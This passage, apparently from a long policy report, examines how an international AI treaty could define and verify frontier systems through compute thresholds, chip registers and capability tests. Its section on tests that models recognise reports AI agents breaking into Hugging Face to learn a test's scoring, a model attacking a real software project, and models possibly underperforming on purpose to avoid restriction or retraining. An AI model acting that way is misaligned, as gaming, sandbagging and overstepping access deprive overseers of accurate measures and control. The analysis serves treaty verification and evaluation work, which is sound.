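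A ban at 10^27 FLOP is much easier to check. A violator would need 100,000 chips for most of a year, and would struggle to keep a site that large secret for that long. Even 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 chips about ten months. Inspectors could therefore most easily verify the bans that allow the most powerful models. But a draft with a high limit on total compute can still be hard to verify if it also sets a low limit on computing speed. *A Narrow Path* bans clusters starting at about 10,000 H100s, which is at the edge of what Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable, but requires licences starting at about 100, which is far below it.

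The figure of 10,000 relies on thin evidence from a single public study. A program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the study's sample and missed every one below, but the sample included few of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the study shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not show that smaller sites cannot be detected. Intelligence agencies may be able to do much better than researchers using public data.

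Their analysis has other limits that make the outlook worse. They assume that nobody is hiding anything, though they think a determined state might conceal a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider only specialised AI chips, not consumer hardware. They also ask only what is technically feasible, setting aside legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Finally, newer chips do more work in less space, so a site with a given computing capacity will become smaller and harder to recognise.

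### Registering the chips instead

MIRI had reached similar conclusions about detection before this study appeared. Scher and colleagues expected sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, were unsure about sites with 1,000, and thought those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. It says it gave little priority to ease of monitoring when it chose its thresholds, because a higher threshold would be easier to check but might permit something catastrophic.

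Its solution is to make governments account for the chips themselves. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster above the limit on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It would also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Nobody could move chips without two weeks' notice and approval, and broken ones would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction. Owners would keep their property, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

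A government has much better ways to find chips within its borders than other countries have with satellites. It can require owners to report their chips, check distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and send police where it suspects smuggling. New chips should be easier to follow than old ones, because only a few companies make most of the processors and the memory they need. The treaty's officials would track each chip from the factory to a declared facility.

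The difficulty is with chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and they expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. A cluster of 1,000 chips would be only one in a thousand of those, or about one in 20,000 of all the chips in the world. A register would therefore have to be almost complete to rule out a single hidden cluster that could break MIRI's ban in a month.

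The register also depends on honest governments. A state can search for chips that a company hides, but its search won't reveal chips the state itself is hiding. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding some. They would let states demand inspections at short notice, protect whistleblowers, and rely on the American and Chinese intelligence services to check each other. That leaves informants as the main safeguard for the smallest clusters.

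There is also a gap at the start, because the ban on training would apply from the first day but states would have 120 days to complete the register. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish four runs of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged alternative in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days. This would deal with the most powerful sites first but give states more time to hide the smaller ones.

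*Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, argues that current AI chips already have the security features needed for a first version of his scheme, in which a large cluster would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. A few manufacturers could then enforce the limits, and inspectors would have less to do. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic. They cite a 2024 estimate that features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since. They also argue that officials would still have to locate existing chips, because owners who can't be found could refuse the necessary update.

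Nuclear diplomats also had to choose between the limit they wanted and the limit they could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because the parties could not reliably detect them, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. Negotiators could similarly begin with a ban at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, which inspectors might be able to verify now, and lower the threshold as the register becomes more complete. MIRI would object that one training run under a generous limit might produce a system that nobody could contain, whereas a nuclear test above the limit does not make later tests impossible to control.

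## Why equal compute does not mean equal capability

OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but GPT-5 was more capable. A regulator ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Several factors weaken the link between training compute and capability, and they differ in size and in what a treaty could do about them.

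### Better methods and data

Algorithmic progress, such as a design that learns more from each example or cleaner training data, lets a smaller training run produce an equally good model. MIRI's assumption that this cuts the compute needed by two-thirds a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

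Halving every eight months means a fall of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, in a year, which people usually round to three. At a threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today takes:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year
- 1.1 × 10^24 after two years
- 4 × 10^22 after five years.

In about two years, then, a developer could match a model at the EU's threshold with a tenth of the compute. The confidence interval for this tenfold reduction runs from 17 months to almost four years.

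Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year, so the cost of a fixed capability falls almost fourfold a year. In its example, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten thought governments could find most sites of 10,000 chips but far fewer of 1,000. Two years of progress could therefore be enough for a project to escape detection.

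Recent estimates of the yearly fall are mostly higher than threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites roughly two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines estimates of models' capabilities with their training compute and release dates, gives about sixfold, or ninefold among frontier models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a best guess of tenfold, this time including post-training.

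| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Time for 10^25 FLOP to become 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | 9 times | 3 to 40 | 13 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 12 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability would fall tenfold in less than seven months. The paper tracks the model that has reached each level with the least training compute so far, and its result depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

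The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because tests stop being useful once models score near the top. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. Ho concedes that one of his papers assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower. A simpler comparison gives a more modest estimate, that the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of two to five each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on a broad test of knowledge. Negotiators could reasonably plan for threefold progress a year, but they would be unwise to rely on it being that slow.

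GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that changes in design could explain a gain that large. He thinks most of it comes from better data, since companies now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it for the tasks they care about.

Another reason may be that some improvements work much better in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP puts the difference at more than 20,000 times. If that is right, a limit on training compute also holds back much of the benefit of better methods, and small runs improve more slowly than the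 headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 100,000. A compute limit also might not slow the gains from better data.

### Reinforcement learning

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's low training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length before answering. Epoch found that, on some tests, this step was as large an improvement as the transformer, which reduced the compute needed roughly sevenfold.

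The laws and drafts that count post-training compute give it the same weight as pre-training compute. Suppose two developers each use 5 × 10^25 FLOP. One uses all of it for pre-training, and the other uses half for post-training on practice problems in mathematics and programming. The second model would probably be much better at long technical tasks. Drafters can't fix this by giving post-training operations a higher weight, because companies publish too little about their post-training for anyone to calculate one.

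### Distillation

Distilling a strong model's skill into a weaker one takes less compute than training the weaker model to develop it on its own. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. DistilBERT was a small model of an older kind, so the reduction in compute may differ for frontier systems.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI models to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a thousandth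 of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring of training starts under MIRI's draft.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, partly through resellers that hid their customers' identities. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

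Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but distilling those two models cannot explain why R1 was so good when it came out.

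China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

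Public figures are consistent with either view. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Yet in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If everyone's methods became ten times more efficient each year, a company with a tenth of the compute would be about a year behind. If they became three times more efficient each year, it would be more than two years behind.

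The actual gap is shorter, so something else has probably helped. Distillation is an obvious candidate, and good engineers and published research are others. The comparison is rough, because compute spending covers much more than training, and the seven-month figure is for the best Chinese models, which often come from other companies.

Distillation spreads capabilities more easily than it extends them. The weaker model cannot reproduce everything the stronger one can do, and its developer still needs advanced chips, as AsiaOne points out. A treaty that keeps the most capable models below some level also limits what others can distil from them. But if the treaty is meant to stop an existing capability from spreading beyond a few developers, a threshold on the copying developer's compute would do very little. Ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a thousandth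 of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3.

Controls are better placed on access to the stronger model. The US agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. This is impossible once a developer has published the model's parameters. According to Ansari, distillation, like training compute, is not independently checked.

### Starting from existing models

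Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, identify four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model by adding parameters, or use more compute on inference. In the first three cases, the developer benefits from training that someone else may have paid for.

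Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the model. If a company trained it for another 10^22 FLOP, the resulting model would have about 500 times as much compute behind it as the company itself had used. The European Commission's rule on reused models works in this case if the company knows the original compute and discloses where its model came from.

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is 2% of the original compute in this example. The limit applies to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors would still have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could refuse a company that repeatedly asked to train the same model further.

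### Inference and teams of agents

A developer can also get more capability from a model after training. The model can reason for longer before answering, or attempt a problem a thousand times so that the developer can keep the best attempt. Additional software can give it tools and a memory, and let many copies divide up a job. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the developer uses enough compute for inference. Repeated attempts help most where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

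In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. To estimate the compute roughly, suppose each agent ran a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and produced 50 tokens a second.

- Together the agents would write 10,000 × 50 × 88 × 3,600, or about 1.6 × 10^11 tokens.
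- At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, that takes about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Spread over 88 hours, the rate is about 10^17 FLOP/s.

This is about a three-thousandth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Even if the true figure were 30 times higher, it would add only 1% to that total, so a treaty could not solve the problem by counting inference towards the training threshold. The threshold would still have applied to the model behind the agents, but it applies in the same way whether a developer runs one copy or 10,000.

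Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The same chips can therefore support more agents each year. Spending more on inference also raises a model's scores on capability tests, which complicates thresholds based on those scores.

### Whether a fixed threshold can still work

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds would fail. According to Ansari, she says the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also miss gains made during inference, and much of what a model can do depends on how people use it.

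Defenders of thresholds can reply that compute still matters a great deal. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed even more than better methods to language models' improvement between 2012 and 2023. Developers with the most compute also use the newest methods, so a threshold can still identify most of the strongest models at a given time. Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari accepts compute as a first filter, followed by other checks.

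That reply deals with only half of Hooker's objection. Later tests can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, but nobody tests a dangerous model below it.

A filter still provides some warning. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and governments test every model above 10^25. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, governments have one to two years before a developer can reach it below the threshold. They can use that time to prepare defences or change the rule. This works only while large developers reach dangerous capabilities first, and distillation could make the warning much shorter. Governments would get less such warning under an outright ban on large training runs, because nobody would be allowed to train the large model that revealed the danger.

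### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would try to slow algorithmic progress itself by restricting research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international office would classify each activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and share it with the office. Governments could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research, or let anyone in their territory carry it out. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

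The restrictions could be useful even if they worked imperfectly. If they halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to reach a given capability would take four years instead of two to fall tenfold.

Inspectors would check the code for training runs above 10^22 FLOP against a list of approved methods. An unlisted method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Under the draft, methods include model designs, training procedures, and ways of selecting and generating data. Including data makes sense if most recent gains come from it, but officials would then have to decide whether a new way of cleaning text is a new method.

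The list also has two large gaps. Developers could use any method in runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the definition leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A company could therefore build a better team of agents around an old model without using an unlisted method. MIRI's commentary says that the research restrictions should also cover inference algorithms, but the article mentions only training methods.

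Some research would be hard to classify. If a hospital found a more efficient way to train a diagnostic model, the same method might also work for chatbots. Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and the geneticists who agreed in 1975 not to do certain experiments. They admit that AI is a harder case because the knowledge is already widespread in private companies. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and that millions know the basics.

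American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. This might uncover a large secret programme, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could easily escape notice, and their approach might not need many chips.

Much of the research may also stop depending on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts developers could automate algorithmic research relatively early, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this has begun. Interviews with staff would reveal little about what thousands of AI agents had tried overnight, so the treaty would also need some control over how developers run their models.

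### Duties on inference

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the running of AI models. Major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but it works only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill and resources. None of the 20 was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case a treaty between rivals has to address. The readiness ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

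Some controls work better for training than for inference. A cloud company can check the identity of the few customers who rent thousands of chips for months. Inference involves vast numbers of small, automated requests, and a user can divide a project among many accounts. The company could learn more by reading the requests, but that would invade users' privacy. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, though controls on the provider's platform may remain. Nobody can reliably apply either kind of control to a published model running on a private computer.

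Scher and colleagues propose limiting data centres to slow cables between chips, a physical control that would not require anyone to read requests. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with only slow cables could run existing models but would struggle to train new ones. This would help enforce a limit on training, but it would not restrict what agents did with an existing model. They acknowledge that inspectors can check whether a new model is being created much more easily than they can check that an old one is not doing dangerous work.

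Duties on inference would also make it harder to regulate development and deployment separately. Running a model usually counts as deployment, but developers also run models during development to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, write training data for other models, and search for better methods. The chips perform the same kinds of operation for these tasks as they do when serving customers.

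A treaty could limit inference by scale, regardless of purpose, but a popular chatbot might then exceed a limit meant for automated research. It could instead limit inference for particular purposes, as SB 27 would do for frontier research in California. Inspectors would then have to find out what AI agents were working on, which could require foreign officials to examine companies' confidential work. This would lose one advantage of placing duties on development, which is that inspectors can look for large clusters of chips instead of monitoring what people do with AI.

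A limit based on scale would also have to be very low to cover a project like the Navier–Stokes run. At the rate in the example, 10,000 agents need about 100 H100s running at full speed, or a few hundred in practice. Aguirre's proposed ban on running models starts at 1,000 times the full speed of those 100 H100s. Inspectors would also struggle to find a site with only a few hundred chips.

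## Defining frontier systems by measured capability

Governments could avoid many of these problems by regulating models according to what they can do. Such a rule would cover a small model that had learned hacking from a larger one, however little compute that took, and would leave out a very large weather model.

The US government has already restricted models based on their capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials had found that it had capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

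Those officials were judging finished models from American companies. A treaty on development needs a definition that rival states would apply in the same way before a model is finished. The definition could be relative, comparing a model with other models, or absolute, specifying an ability or a level of performance.

### Comparing models with their rivals

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, uses a relative definition in its membership rules: a general-purpose model is frontier if it outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary tests or tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of AI companies and applies the term to general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

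Both definitions keep up with progress without anyone having to amend them, which is useful for a duty to report or to allow audits. They work badly in a treaty that halts progress. Suppose a halt begins on 1 January 2027, when the four best models have these scores on some general test:

| Model | Released | Score | Frontier on 1 January 2027? | Frontier on 1 January 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
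| A | December 2026 | 160 | Yes | Yes |
| B | September 2026 | 158 | Yes | No |
| C | March 2026 | 154 | Yes | No |
| D | November 2025 | 150 | Yes | No |

Both definitions give the same answers. By 2028, model A has been in wide use for more than a year, so B, C and D no longer outperform every model that has been in wide use that long. They have also been behind the best model for more than a year. Their developers could stop protecting them from theft or testing them for misuse, although the models are as dangerous as before.

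If the treaty bans the training of frontier models, a relative definition also lets every other developer catch up. In 2028, a company could lawfully train a model that scored 159, because it would not beat A. Some governments might accept that because A already exists, but others would object to ten more companies, or a hostile state, having a system of that quality. If a company broke the treaty by training a model that scored 170 and kept it in wide use for a year, the Forum's definition would then allow everyone else to train models that scored up to 170.

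Neither definition was written for a halt, but drafters could adapt both. They could replace the year with a fixed difference in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models improve each year by about as much as OpenAI's did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so a treaty could cover every model within that distance of the best for as long as the halt lasts. They could also compare new models with the best one on the day of signature. Drafters would still have to decide whether unreleased models count, because a company may have a stronger one that no inspector has seen. A treaty that fixes the point of comparison also has, in effect, an absolute definition, so it needs a way to measure that level of capability.

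### Naming a dangerous ability

Absolute definitions are common in AI companies' safety frameworks, which explain how developers will handle severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds, most frameworks name specific capabilities that could make a model's risks unacceptable unless the developer takes precautions. The brief gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Frameworks also commonly cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

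In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on similar red lines for governments to adopt. They said no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or copy or improve itself without human approval. Their list also forbids systems from seeking undue power, but this is a limit on behavior, so a test of what a system is able to do can't determine whether it complies.

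A definition based on named abilities is tied more directly to the danger than one based on compute. It also doesn't depend on what rivals have built, so a model that could help start an epidemic would remain covered during a halt. The list of abilities can become outdated if defences improve or a new danger appears, but it needs revising less often than a compute threshold.

A capability threshold is difficult to word. Governments could agree that no model should "substantially" help with a biological weapon and still disagree about which models do. They would need to settle whether the help is for a novice or a trained biologist, and whether to compare it with a search engine or with models already on the market. One way to measure the help is to give some novices access to the model and others only the internet, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory task. The treaty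 would then have to state how large a difference between the groups counts as substantial.

The Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise between limits on compute and limits on risk itself, because developers can measure capabilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of flights and failures, but frontier AI has no such history.

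### Turning capability into a number

The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, shows how quickly a benchmark score becomes outdated. In the paper that introduced the test in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though it let the model use tools, which probably accounts for part of the rise. A treaty limit of 50% set in early 2025 would have been more than six times the best score at the time, and developers would have passed it in under two years.

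A score of 50% reflects as much knowledge today as it would have in 2025, so if that level were dangerous, it would still be the right limit. But the score no longer identifies the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says benchmarks usually reach saturation within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Test questions can also leak into later models' training data.

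Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can place easy and hard benchmarks on one scale and compare models that have no benchmark in common.

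For example, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of about 139 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 and scored 19%. A curve through just those two results would reach 50% at an ECI of about 147. On an easier set of competition problems, GPT-5 mini scored 78%.

The numbers on the scale are a convention. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and one version of GPT-5 at 150, and planned to keep those values roughly constant as it added benchmarks. Other models' values could still change when the set of tests changes. A treaty that used the index would need to specify the tests and how to combine them, or name a body that both sides trusted to make those choices. An increase from 150 to 160 also may not represent the same gain in ability as one from 140 to 150.

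A general index has another drawback for a treaty aimed at particular dangers: a model's score can rise because it got better at mathematics, even if its knowledge of biology stayed the same. High scores also may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

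### Time horizons

METR expresses capability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records their times, gives the same tasks to the agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. If an agent completed 90% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks, a curve through those two points would cross 50% at about two hours.

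When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

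The horizon grows about threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the current 3.6-month doubling time, developers starting from 27 hours would reach a treaty limit of 100 hours in under seven months. A legislator can understand a 100-hour limit much more easily than an ECI of 160.

An official cannot tell from a tenfold increase in a model's time horizon alone how much the model has improved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are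 tenfold increases.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how the results would change if METR's human times were wrong, since METR bases some on only a few attempts and estimates others without any successful one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that size, the true figure for the 27-hour result could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The measure is therefore better for tracking how fast AI is improving than for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold.

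METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A treaty that used benchmark horizons to decide when AI could replace researchers might therefore impose limits much too early. This criticism applies less to hacking, where it is usually clear to the attacker whether an attempt has worked, as it is in a benchmark.

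As the tasks get longer, measurement gets harder and more expensive. To time three people on each of 20 tasks that take 100 hours, METR would have to pay for 6,000 hours of expert work, about three years for one full-time employee. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubted that colleagues could create software tasks hard enough to measure AI agents through the end of 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Once models do this on most tasks, human performance is no longer a useful upper limit for the scale.

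### How the test budget changes the score

A test result also depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured this effect. The main experiment gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than testers usually allow. Each model made ten separate attempts at each task. When an attempt grew too long for the model to hold in memory, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

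The models could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In half the attempts, the software reported whether an answer was right or, on the medical test, gave a partial score. In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
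| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the software gave models feedback on whether their answers were right, and 8.3 points when it did not.

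The researchers also used data from two hacking tests, which matter more for a treaty. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In a simulated 32-stage attack on a computer network, three of the five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Inspectors who stopped at those limits could not rule out that the models could do more with a larger budget.

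Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. If a treaty fixed the budget for its official tests, the tests could therefore underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

The study's scoring favors the models because it counts a task as solved if any submission was right. That is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker needs to succeed only once, but much less so for medical advice. The results may still understate what the models can do, because McFadyen and colleagues used simple, general methods. They expect that adapting the software to a particular test could get more out of the same model.

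They recommend reporting a score for each level of inference compute and comparing models at equal budgets. Drafters could include a budget in the threshold, for example a success rate of 20% on a set of hacking tasks using up to 100 million tokens per task. The right budget depends on which attackers the governments fear, since a state can afford far more attempts than a lone criminal. If inference becomes cheaper each year, a fixed token budget will correspond to an attacker with less and less money.

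### Tests that models recognise and rivals distrust

Models can sometimes recognise a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so mainly to learn how their test was scored. An agent that finds out the scoring method can get a score that overstates its capability. A model could also do worse on purpose, if it had learned that a high score on a dangerous task leads developers to restrict or retrain it.

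Models that can tell they are being tested cause the most trouble for tests of conduct. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that it had replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the lower attack rate is weak evidence of how they would behave outside one. Capability tests are less affected, because a model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure is still ambiguous, since the model may have been unable to complete the attack or may have held back.

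If a treaty restricted models above a certain score, a developer could also deliberately lower its model's score by submitting a weakened version, training the model to refuse certain questions, or supplying poor software for the agent. Inspectors would need to test the model themselves, with their own tools, and perhaps train it a little further to remove refusals. They would also need to know that the company had no better model elsewhere, which no test can show. A capability rule therefore still depends on finding the chips and the training runs.

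Even when developers cooperate with testing, outsiders still have to rely on trust. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's assessment to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Both organisations worked in the same country and had agreed to cooperate. An American or Chinese company would have more reason to withhold such material from the other country's inspectors.

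Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance an audit might provide. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Rival governments would want assurance close to the highest level. An audit can also become outdated within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

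### Getting an answer early enough

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a government that relies on capability alone has to let training begin. The usual solution is to test during training. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, would have developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should run such tests, and 93% agreed that they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

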